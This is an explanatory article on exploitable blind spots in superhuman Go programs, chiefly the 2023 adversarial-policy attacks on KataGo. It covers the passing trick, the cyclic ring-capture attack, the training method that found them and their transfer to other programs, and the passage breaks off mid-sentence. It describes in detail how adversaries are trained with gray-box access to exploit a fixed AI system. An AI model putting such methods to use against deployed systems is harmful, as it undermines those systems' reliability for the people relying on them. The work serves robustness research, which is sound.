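# Exploitable blind spots in superhuman game-playing systems and what they imply

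## What does it mean to call a game program superhuman?

An exploitable blind spot is a class of positions that a generally strong game-playing program reliably misjudges, so an opponent can gain an advantage by steering the game into them. The best-studied cases come from the board game Go, in which programs overtook the strongest professionals in 2017. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, loses to a simple strategy that a good amateur can carry out without a computer's help. The finding matters to AI safety because it shows that a program can be far better than humans at a task without being reliable at it, a distinction people often miss.

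"Superhuman" usually describes average-case performance, meaning how well a system does against ordinary opponents. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent best able to beat it. A long record of wins over professionals is strong evidence about the average case but much weaker evidence about the worst case, because the professionals were trying to play good Go and had no reason to look for a line of play that a particular program handles badly.

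### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones of their colour on the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with Black going first. A stone never moves once placed, but the opponent can capture it. John Tromp and Bill Taylor give the full rules in ten short statements in *The game of Go*, and KataGo trained on variants of these rules.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the opponent removes the whole group from the board.

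Whether a group can survive depends on its eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that the group encloses. If a group has only a single one-point eye, the opponent can capture it by filling every outside liberty and then playing in the eye, which takes the last liberty. This doesn't work against two separate eyes, because a stone played in either eye has no liberties and the group still has a liberty in the other. Players call such a group alive. A group that cannot make two eyes, link up with a living group or capture the stones around it is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Players usually leave dead stones where they are, since the moves needed to capture them are more useful elsewhere.

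Sometimes neither of two neighbouring enemy groups has two eyes. Each side then tries to fill the other's liberties first, and the outcome of this capturing race often depends on how many liberties each group has. In the simplest case, a group with five liberties beats a group with four, whoever moves first. The shape of the groups does not matter.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that only their stones surround. White also receives fixed compensation for moving second, which was 6.5 points in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo's rules have no such step, so the board is counted largely as it stands. An uncaptured dead stone therefore still scores for its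 owner, and it can prevent the opponent from scoring any of the empty territory around it. The version of the rules that Wang and colleagues used removes dead stones only inside areas whose owner could pass on every turn and still lose nothing.

Captures can also make a game repeat itself. If Black captures a single white stone and White then captures the stone that took it, the board returns to its position two moves earlier. Many rule sets therefore include a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. White must play elsewhere before recapturing, and Black may fill the gap in the meantime.

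Go players of unequal strength can use handicap stones. The weaker player takes Black and puts several stones on the board before White's first move, roughly one for each rank of difference, up to a customary limit of nine. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) lists the ranks from 30 kyu for a beginner, through the amateur dan grades to 7 dan, and then through the professional grades to 9 dan.

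### How the program chooses a move

The first Go program dates from 1968, and Grace estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the best humans. In May 2017 AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. By October a successor had won 89 out of 100 games against that version.

The successor learned without any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) generalized its method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The resulting program, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. KataGo uses the same method with many refinements.

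The core of the program is a neural network, a large mathematical function with parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The network takes a board position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives each possible move a probability that reflects how promising it is. The value is a single number that estimates how the game will end. People often speak of a policy network and a value network, but in AlphaZero and KataGo one network produces both outputs.

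A program can play straight from its policy. It plays much better if it first searches, that is, if it tries out continuations and checks where they lead. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move *c* with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, where he introduced KataGo, defines the score as

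$$\text{score}(c) = V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(c)}$$

*V(c)* is the average value of the positions examined so far after move *c*, *P(c)* is the probability the policy gives the move, *N(c)* is the number of rounds that have gone through it, and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the total for all the moves. When a round reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it with the network, and includes the resulting value in the averages for the moves that led there. After a fixed number of rounds, the program plays the move that most rounds went through, or picks a move at random, with higher odds for moves that more rounds went through. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move, where one visit means no search.

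A small calculation shows how much the search depends on the policy. Suppose that 99 of the first 100 rounds went through move A, which has a policy probability of 0.60 and an average value of 0.55. Move B has a probability of 0.01, and its single round returned a value of 0.40. Move A scores 0.55 + 0.066 = 0.616 and move B scores 0.40 + 0.055 = 0.455, so the search continues with A. If nothing else changes, it does not try B again until the total is near 1,000 rounds. If the policy had given B a probability of 0.20, B would have scored 1.50 and received the next round. Search therefore corrects the network's errors, but it mainly examines moves that the network already favors. This selectivity also makes the method efficient. Silver and colleagues report that in chess AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

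Training needs no teacher. In self-play the program plays both sides of the board, starting from random parameters and therefore from random moves, and after each batch of games it adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the value *v* the network predicted with the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second compares the policy **p** with π, the share of the search that went to each move. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. Because the search usually picks better moves than the raw policy does, copying the search improves the policy, and a better policy improves the next search. Random noise at the start of each search (a quarter of the weight in KataGo) makes the program try moves that its policy would neglect.

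KataGo did this with far less computation. Wu trained his main version on 4.2 million games in 19 days, using at most 28 graphics processors, and estimated a fifty-fold reduction in computation relative to comparable programs. One of his additions was to have the network predict who will own each point of the board at the end, so that it learns from a lost game which region it misjudged as well as that it lost. Volunteers have since trained KataGo much further. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network they attacked had taken at least 15,881 processor-days and about 57 million games to train.

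### KataGo on the human scale

Go players, like chess players, measure strength in Elo points. A player with a lead of *d* points is expected to win 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>) of the games, so a 400-point lead corresponds to about ten wins in eleven. KataGo has not played a long series of rated games against top professionals, so estimates of its strength rely on a chain of comparisons.

Wang and colleagues based their estimate on ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players while examining 80,000 positions a move. They assumed that it would beat the best living player, rated 3845, at least nine times in ten, which puts it at 4245 or more. A later version of ELF was about 150 points stronger, and the first published KataGo was slightly stronger than that at equal search, so they rated that KataGo at 4395 with 80,000 visits. The 2022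 network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against this older KataGo at 1,600 visits, which implies a gap of about 823 points. Raising the older program from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds an extrapolated 834 points. Subtracting both figures from 4395 puts the 2022 network without search at 2738, the level of a weak professional.

A separate check on the Go server KGS agrees fairly well. A slightly earlier network playing there without search held a rank like that of a top-100 European player. Search adds strength quickly. Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 network surpasses all humans from about 128 visits, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that 64 were enough for a network from late 2023.

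| Network and search | Estimated Elo | Human comparison | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no search | 2738 | weak professional | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network, 8 visits | 3063 | among the top 500 in the world | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network, 512 visits | 4500 | over 600 points above the top player | Wang and colleagues |
| Late-2023 network, 64 visits | 3951 | above the best human rating to May 2024, 3877 | Tseng and colleagues |
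| Network retrained against attacks, 4,096 visits | 5017 | 1,140 points above that rating | Tseng and colleagues |

The retrained network in the last row is 107 points weaker than the original, but the formula still predicts that the best human in history would win only about one game in 700 against it.

The lower rows of the table are more reliable as rankings than as numbers. A record of 20 wins to none is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true win rate of only 83%, and several steps in the calculation are extrapolations. The evidence is even weaker for play without search. Wang and colleagues call the raw policy "competitive with top professionals" in their main text, but their appendix supports only the lower level in the table. At 4,096 visits, the margin is so wide that an error of several hundred points would not change the conclusion. More fundamentally, the whole calculation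 uses Elo, which gives each player a single number and so assumes that strength is one quantity that determines the odds in every pairing.

### Exploitability

Game theory supplies a measure of worst-case performance that does without that assumption. Let a strategy be a complete plan for playing a game, and let *u*(τ, σ) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy τ against an opponent who uses σ, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The best response to σ is the strategy τ that makes this payoff as large as possible. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy secures at least a fixed average payoff, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of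 σ is what a best response earns beyond that value:

$$\text{expl}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau, \sigma) - v$$

where *v* is what the attacking side would get if both sides played perfectly.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the definition. Its value is zero, and the equilibrium strategy plays each of the three moves a third of the time. Against a large field of opponents equally divided between rock, paper and scissors, a player who always plays rock draws a third of the games, wins a third and loses a third, for an average score of zero. A perfect player would average the same against that field. But an opponent who notices that the player always chooses rock can play paper and win every game.

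A player with a milder habit might choose rock 40% of the time, paper 30%, and scissors 30%. Always playing paper against this player wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, a gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock gains nothing, and always playing scissors loses 0.1 per game, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1.

| Strategy | Score against the mixed field | Best response | Exploitability |
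|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | always paper | 1 |
| 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | 0 | always paper | 0.1 |
| A third each | 0 | anything | 0 |

The middle columns show that no number of games against the mixed field would tell these players apart, so a league table would list them as equals. "Always paper" is the best response to "always rock", but it is exactly as exploitable.

A perfect player is easier to imagine in Go than in rock-paper-scissors. Players move in turn and see the whole board, so perfect play needs no randomness, and a program is exploitable only because it makes mistakes. But the strict measure is very coarse in Go. White's compensation includes a half-point, so there are no draws, and one colour must have a forced win from the empty board, though nobody knows which. A program that can always be led into one losing mistake when it holds the winning colour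 would lose every game to a perfect opponent. By that standard, any program short of perfection may count as fully exploitable. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo "must have weak spots", since Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions and optimal play is out of reach.

The game's size also rules out calculating the best response exactly. Researchers can instead train an adversary, a player whose strategy aims to beat one fixed program, the victim. The adversary's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If the adversary wins 90% of its games and plays both colours equally often, that exploitability is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, on a scale that ends at 1. The informative questions are then how much effort it takes to find such an adversary and how it plays. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation their adversaries required, along with their win rates.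 Otherwise they could have claimed a successful "attack" by training KataGo for longer and letting the stronger copy beat the weaker one.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A stronger player and an exploiter both beat the victim, so telling them apart requires their results against other players as well as their win rates against the victim. If A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, Elo multiplies the two odds of three to one and predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten. In a transitive game, such predictions are roughly right, and players can be ranked on a single scale of strength. The pattern fails when results are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as with paper, rock and scissors.

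If an adversary beat KataGo through a deeper grasp of Go, that grasp would also help it against ordinary human players, because good moves work against any opponent. If it instead loses to players whom KataGo beats easily, its success must come from something particular to KataGo. Wang and colleagues adopted this pattern as their test for an exploit, and their adversaries meet it, since they beat KataGo but lose even to human amateurs.

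A positive result on this test is good evidence of a specific weakness, but a negative result does not prove that a program has none. A very strong player who also knew the program's blind spot would beat everybody, so the results would not form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Elo-based ratings cannot represent such a circle. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, compared search methods across more than 400 games and used other ranking methods because circular results would have distorted the usual rankings.

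### Why self-play looked like a safeguard

Before anyone attacked KataGo, there were decent reasons to expect it to have few easy exploits. In self-play, the program always faces an opponent of its own strength. If the search finds a flaw, the opponent exploits it and wins, the result changes the value estimates, and later versions avoid the position. Wang and colleagues describe the same expectation, that self-play will tend to have found the easy exploits already and made the victim resistant to them.

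Mathematical results seemed to support this, because idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. Rock-paper-scissors again shows how. If each player simply plays whatever beats the opponent's latest move, play cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Suppose instead that each player chooses the best response to the opponent's whole record so far. A record heavy in rock makes paper the better choice, the growing share of paper then makes scissors the better choice, and over a long run the proportions settle towards a third each. Wang and colleagues trace the convergence results back to work by Brown in 1951, which was extended in 2015 to games that unfold over many moves.

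KataGo's training only resembles this procedure. The idealised player computes an exact best response to everything the opponent has ever done, whereas KataGo nudges a network towards the results of a limited search and learns from a moving window of recent games. At the end of Wu's main run, that window held about 22 million of the 241 million training positions. The theorem was therefore a reason to hope that KataGo would be hard to exploit, but not a guarantee. Li and colleagues note that AlphaZero-style search excels in games where both players see everything, but cannot minimise exploitability in games with hidden cards, such as poker. For those games, researchers have developed training methods that aim directly at equilibrium.

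Theorists knew that self-play can cycle through strategies when a game is non-transitive. But in 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. Beginners may beat each other with various tricks, but among experts the better player should mostly win. On this view, cycling happens early in training, and a program as strong as KataGo should be past it.

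Tseng and colleagues list other advantages of Go. The programs play far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and because one side's gain is the other's loss, there is no fundamental trade-off between playing well on average and playing safely. An image classifier has none of these protections, and its attacker may alter any pixel. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

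## How did an amateur beat superhuman Go programs?

The amateur was Kellin Pelrine, a strong American player and a member of the team that attacked KataGo. He won 14 of 15 games on the Go server KGS against a KataGo-based program, the strongest on the server at the time, without computer help during play. He had learned the strategy from the game records of an adversary that the team had trained against KataGo.

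### How the team trained an adversary

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has gray-box access to the victim, KataGo, which means it can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see the network's weights, or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the program can run the network this way. The victim stays fixed, so it does not learn from its losses. During a game, the attacker can only place a stone or pass.

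KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary instead played all its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo, a procedure the team calls victim-play, and learned only from its own turns. If it had also learned from KataGo's turns, it would have learned to imitate KataGo.

The search needed a change as well. In ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, a program predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, which is reasonable when the opponent is a copy of itself. Against a very different opponent the predictions are wrong. The adversary's search therefore uses the victim's network whenever it is the victim's turn. From a position *x* in the tree, the next step is

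$$\text{next}(x)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\arg\max_{c}\;\; V(c)+\alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)} & \text{if the adversary is to move}\\[2ex] \text{a random draw from } \pi^{v}(x) & \text{if the victim is to move}\end{cases}$$

The upper line is essentially the score that KataGo's own search uses, and α sets the weight on moves the search has rarely tried. In the lower line, π<sup>v</sup>(x) stands for the probabilities the victim's policy gives to each move. The counts *N* and the averages *V* leave out positions where it is the victim's turn, unless the game has ended there.

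Suppose a move wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim answers correctly, and the victim's policy gives the correct answer a probability of 5%. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply, so with enough rounds it will value the move close to −1, a certain loss. The adversary's search values it at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. The adversary will therefore play a move that any competent opponent would punish if this victim is unlikely to do so.

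This version of the search predicts the victim's moves from its policy alone. It underestimates a victim that also searches, because searching sometimes finds the correct reply. The team also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. They used the first version, with 600 visits a move, for training and most tests.

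The adversary started from random parameters. Starting from a copy of KataGo's parameters would have required access to them, and the copy might just have become a better Go player without finding any weakness. The adversary's network was far smaller than KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position.

A random player loses practically every game to KataGo, which makes it hard to learn anything. KataGo's training method helped, because its ownership predictions let a network learn even from lost games. The team also used a curriculum, a series of victims of increasing strength. KataGo's developers have published networks from every stage of its training, so the team could start with an early, weak one and move to the next each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary had reached the latest network, the team increased the victim's search in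 steps, up to 131,072 visits a move, and required a 75% win rate before each step.

### The passing trick

Training the first adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It scatters a few stones in KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture them, and then passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Human players would remove those stones as dead, and KataGo would win easily. Under the computer rules, the stones stay on the board, so KataGo scores nothing for the empty area around them and the adversary wins with its corner.

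KataGo badly misjudged its position. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% in all of the games, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one pass away from losing by 86. Wang and colleagues suspect that such positions were too unlike anything in its self-play games. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the positions are not inherently hard for a neural network to judge.

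Much cruder play sometimes works too. The team tried a program that places stones at random along the outermost free lines of the board and passes whenever passing wins. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against the latest KataGo network when KataGo played without search. An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to this program and to one that played at random. None of these crude programs did well once the latest network could search with four visits.

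A little search by KataGo also defeats the trained adversary. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games with its less compute-intensive search and 88% when it fully simulated KataGo. At 16 visits it won only 8% even with the full simulation, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

When the team published this result in November 2022, some Go players did not accept it as a real exploit. A reader in the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* objected that KataGo basically plays by the rules humans use and would have won under them, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed. KataGo lost under the computer rules it was set to play by. Wang and colleagues answer that it had trained on these rules more often than on any other single set, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style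 play. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) add that KataGo has no built-in idea of how humans play, so its safety under human rules is mostly luck. They concede that this luck may explain why nobody had found the flaw earlier, since human opponents could not benefit from it.

The trick exploits a genuine error by KataGo at the game it was playing, but it shows little about how well KataGo handles the fighting and capturing that make up most of Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, told critics at the time that the team was already looking for attacks that did not depend on technicalities of the rules.

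To find one, the team first had to block the passing trick. They changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it would keep even if it passed every turn. The patched program lost none of 1,000 games to the old adversary. It was also nearly as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each.

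The patch introduced a small new weakness. Sometimes two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is to leave the area alone, which late in the game can mean passing. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it filled the liberty and lost its stones. One of the team's later adversaries, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random parameters, won by repeatedly setting up such standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

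### The cyclic attack

The team then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, and a new adversary learned the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring from outside, and captures it. KataGo rates such a ring as safe even when it is about to be captured, possibly because the network counts the ring's liberties more than once.

This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It played only about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but the later games each required a lot of computation because the victim was searching so heavily. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 4.7% won 65%.

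Wang and colleagues report the following results for the two adversaries. KataGo plays above the best humans from about 128 visits.

| Adversary | KataGo's setting | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | no search | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Passing trick | patched, no search | 1,000 | 0% |
| Cyclic attack | patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Cyclic attack | patched, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
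| Cyclic attack | 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic attack | 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Cyclic attack | 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The attack also works on KataGo without the patch, so it doesn't depend on anything the patch introduced. The last two rows are less precise than the others because each covers only 50 games. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from about 58% to 84%, so the difference between the two win rates could be chance. Still, using only 600 visits, the adversary won most of its games against an opponent that can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More visits did not improve the adversary's results, which suggests that it does not win by looking further ahead.

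The adversary wins and loses by large margins. Several of the team worked at the research organisation FAR AI, whose website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has sample games. These include six wins against KataGo at ten million visits, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and two losses, by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so the result depends on whether the capture succeeds.

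An expert Go player on the team looked at games from throughout the adversary's training to see how the strategy developed. Early on, the adversary exploited various mistakes that weak KataGo networks made in counting liberties, with no pattern a person could describe. About 40% of the way through training, a pattern had formed in which the adversary let KataGo build a huge group with few liberties, surrounded it with stones that KataGo could have captured immediately, and waited for KataGo to fill one of its own last liberties. This strategy beat the latest KataGo network when it played without search, but almost never when it used 4,096 visits.

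The adversary began to rely mainly on the rings about halfway through training. They too failed against a searching KataGo until late in training, probably because the capture came so soon after the decisive mistake that the search could detect it. The adversary then learned to set up the capture earlier. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In comparable games against victims with much less search, the average was 6.4 moves.

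### A cyclic game from start to finish

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, in which the adversary plays White against the patched KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary plays poor, unusual moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's place would also be well ahead.

At move 20 the adversary begins to build a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that players would normally consider dead. For the rest of the opening it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo. The team's expert suspects that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it often doesn't respond to moves there.

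Around move 74, the adversary starts using the dead stones again. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds the black stones encircling its small group. Those black stones have by now linked up into a ring, with white stones inside and outside it and no connection to KataGo's other groups.

KataGo could still rescue the ring at any point before move 189, and would then win by a huge margin. The moves needed are simple, and the team's expert thinks that even someone who had been playing for only a few months might find them. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after the adversary's move 189 the ring can no longer be saved. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot make up the loss.

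In games the adversary wins, KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. That estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture and long after the ring has become impossible to save. In some games it swings wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's own estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

The adversary's defeats show that the trap is not very reliable. In each of ten lost games that the team examined, the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, it could have captured the ring but didn't, sometimes because its low-compute search assumed that KataGo would not defend, so it delayed the capture. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another group. KataGo may have detected the danger, but these would also be normal moves for a player tidying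 up a won game.

### A person plays the attack

The adversary's strategy is simple enough to describe in words, and Pelrine learned it by studying the game records. As Wang and colleagues summarise his method, the player first sets up a small group and lets the program surround it with a ring of stones. The player then surrounds the ring and makes its capture certain before the program defends it. Meanwhile, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

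*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay on the result, gives similar instructions. It advises the player to start the race to capture even if a normal count of liberties shows that it is hopeless, because the program will often spend its turns on small, slack moves elsewhere.

One of Pelrine's wins was against KataGo at 100,000 visits, a level far beyond any human. He had his inner group in place by move 36. At move 95 he created a position in which KataGo's best move, filling the gap in its own ring, also helped his attack. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, unable to save any of its stones in that part of the board. He beat a new network that KataGo's developer, David Wu, had trained for a tournament, and which should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary trained against.

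He also beat Leela Zero, another open-source program, at 100,000 visits. FAR AI's *Human games* lists nine more games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and he won six of them. His 14 wins in 15 games on KGS were against JBXKata005, which runs a custom version of KataGo and has no connection to the team. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

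He then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won every time. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's small group was surrounded from the start. By move 141 he had encircled the ring of stones around it, but so loosely that the program could easily have lived or captured key stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227 after losing the ring.

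In Go, an amateur is anyone who has not become a professional, and Pelrine was a strong one, ranked 6 dan, one below the top amateur rank. The online essay compares this to an international master in chess and says most readers could not repeat what he did. Pelrine was more optimistic in the Financial Times report *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*, saying that the strategy is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn and that an intermediate player could use it. This is an expert's guess, because he was the only person who tried the attack in the team's human trials.

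But other people have repeated it. Wang and colleagues list independent wins by humans who used cyclic attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, and Fine Art, a strong Chinese program. In the discussion below the online essay, Tony Wang pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who also appears to have beaten KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Wu himself confirmed the weakness.

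Both adversaries are very weak Go players. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games. The team then put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly 22 ranks below Pelrine's.

This test was imperfect because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, even though its opponents were people. A better model of them might have helped, but the team doubts it would have helped much, because the adversary often fails even against other versions of KataGo.

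### Do other Go programs fall for it?

The team ran the adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training (zero-shot transfer). It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 games (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which had 80,000. Throughout these games, the adversary's search still predicted the moves KataGo would have made.

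These rates are well below 97%, but far higher than a player of the adversary's general strength could achieve. In the discussion of the online essay, Tony Wang calculated that someone who won 3.5% of their games against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, which would place them among the world's best 250 players. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so the equivalent rating would be even higher. The adversary loses to novices, and it won these games by using the cyclic attack.

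In the same discussion, Wu attributed the gap mainly to the fact that the adversary had trained against KataGo and had never played the other programs. He expected that an adversary trained against either of them would also win consistently. When he set up test positions with large rings by hand, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thought a smaller part of the difference might be that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo happen to prefer moves that make a ring harder to set up.

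The adversary's record against KataGo's older networks fits this explanation. Its success depends on the habits of the networks it trained against as well as on the blind spot. The fully trained adversary did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but poorly against a much earlier and weaker one. The team's expert had noticed a possible reason in games from the middle of the adversary's training. When far ahead, the early network makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the large group.

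Pelrine's results against Leela Zero support the same conclusion. He won six games out of nine at 4,096 visits and won again at 100,000, whereas the adversary won only 6% of its games at up to 40,000. The number of games is small and the settings differ, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But Pelrine understood what the attack was for and, unlike the adversary, could adjust when Leela Zero played a move that KataGo would not have played.

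FAR AI lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and Fine Art among the programs vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Separately, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind used a similar training method against a private copy of AlphaZero. They won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it had 800 search visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version's strength was between that of a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman. Gleave and colleagues consider the two attacks distinct and, together, strong evidence that AlphaZero's general approach is vulnerable.

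### Who beat KataGo, the person or the computer?

Newspapers presented Pelrine's wins as a human victory over machines. The Financial Times reported that he had "comprehensively defeated" a top program, but made clear that another computer had identified the flaw. According to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, he won using suggestions from another program. A reader could take this to mean that he had help during the games, but he had none.

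One commenter on the online essay objected to the credit the amateur received, arguing that a computer had done the hard part by finding the strategy he used. The strategy came from a training run that was similar to KataGo's own but, by the commenter's figures, used only 7% to 14% as much computation. KataGo's history supports this objection. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against the program and used it to analyse their games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited the weakness.

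The essay's author replied that this was ordinary preparation. Anyone about to play Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would study his games with a computer and use any refutation it found of his favourite opening. Nobody would then say that the computer had beaten Carlsen. The same would be true if the winning idea came from a friend or from a book Carlsen hadn't read. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever they learned them.

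The commenter was not entirely persuaded. They imagined someone training a program to find Carlsen's weaknesses by testing millions of positions on a perfect simulation of him, and doubted that a person who won using the results would really have beaten him. What happened to KataGo is much closer to this than to an evening spent with an opening book, because the team could run an exact copy of KataGo as often as they liked.

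The author answered that a player still has to remember and apply what the computer found. Nobody can memorise every line of play, so the computer's discovery has to be a general idea that works in many positions. When a human coach supplies such an idea, we call it a tactic or a strategy, and we give the player credit for using it. But the author conceded that if the computer had found a bizarre sequence of opening moves that made Carlsen play at random, a person who used it would not really have beaten him.

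Pelrine's games fit the author's description. He beat Leela Zero, which the adversary had never trained against, and he won with handicaps of up to nine stones, although the adversary had not trained on handicap games. He could not have done either by repeating memorised moves. He was also a much better Go player than the adversary, and needed to be, because he had to hold enough of the board for the capture to win the game. A computer had found the weakness he used, so his results show how easy the blind spot is to use once somebody knows about it, but not that it was easy to find.

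The comparison with Carlsen has another weakness. The author doubted that Carlsen has any flaw a generally weak player could exploit this way, and thought that even if he did, Carlsen would notice after a game or two and change his play. JBXKata005, however, kept building rings for 15 games.

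## Why does so strong a program miss what a club player sees?

A club player finds a group's liberties by counting each empty point next to it once. David Wu, KataGo's author, suspects that the program's network learned a different method, which works for almost every group in normal play but counts the same liberties several times when a group forms a large ring. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he was more than 70% confident that the network's design and the scarcity of rings in its training games are the main reason for the error, even if he has some details wrong.

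### How a network can count a liberty twice

KataGo uses a convolutional neural network, which processes the board in dozens of layers. Each layer computes new numbers for every point from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it. Information therefore travels only one point per layer, apart from some board-wide summaries. Wu compares this to a game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next.

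Such a network can still count the liberties of a long group if each stone passes a running total to its neighbour. Take a line of stones numbered from left to right, let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and assume for simplicity that no liberty touches two stones. The total that reaches stone *i* from the left is

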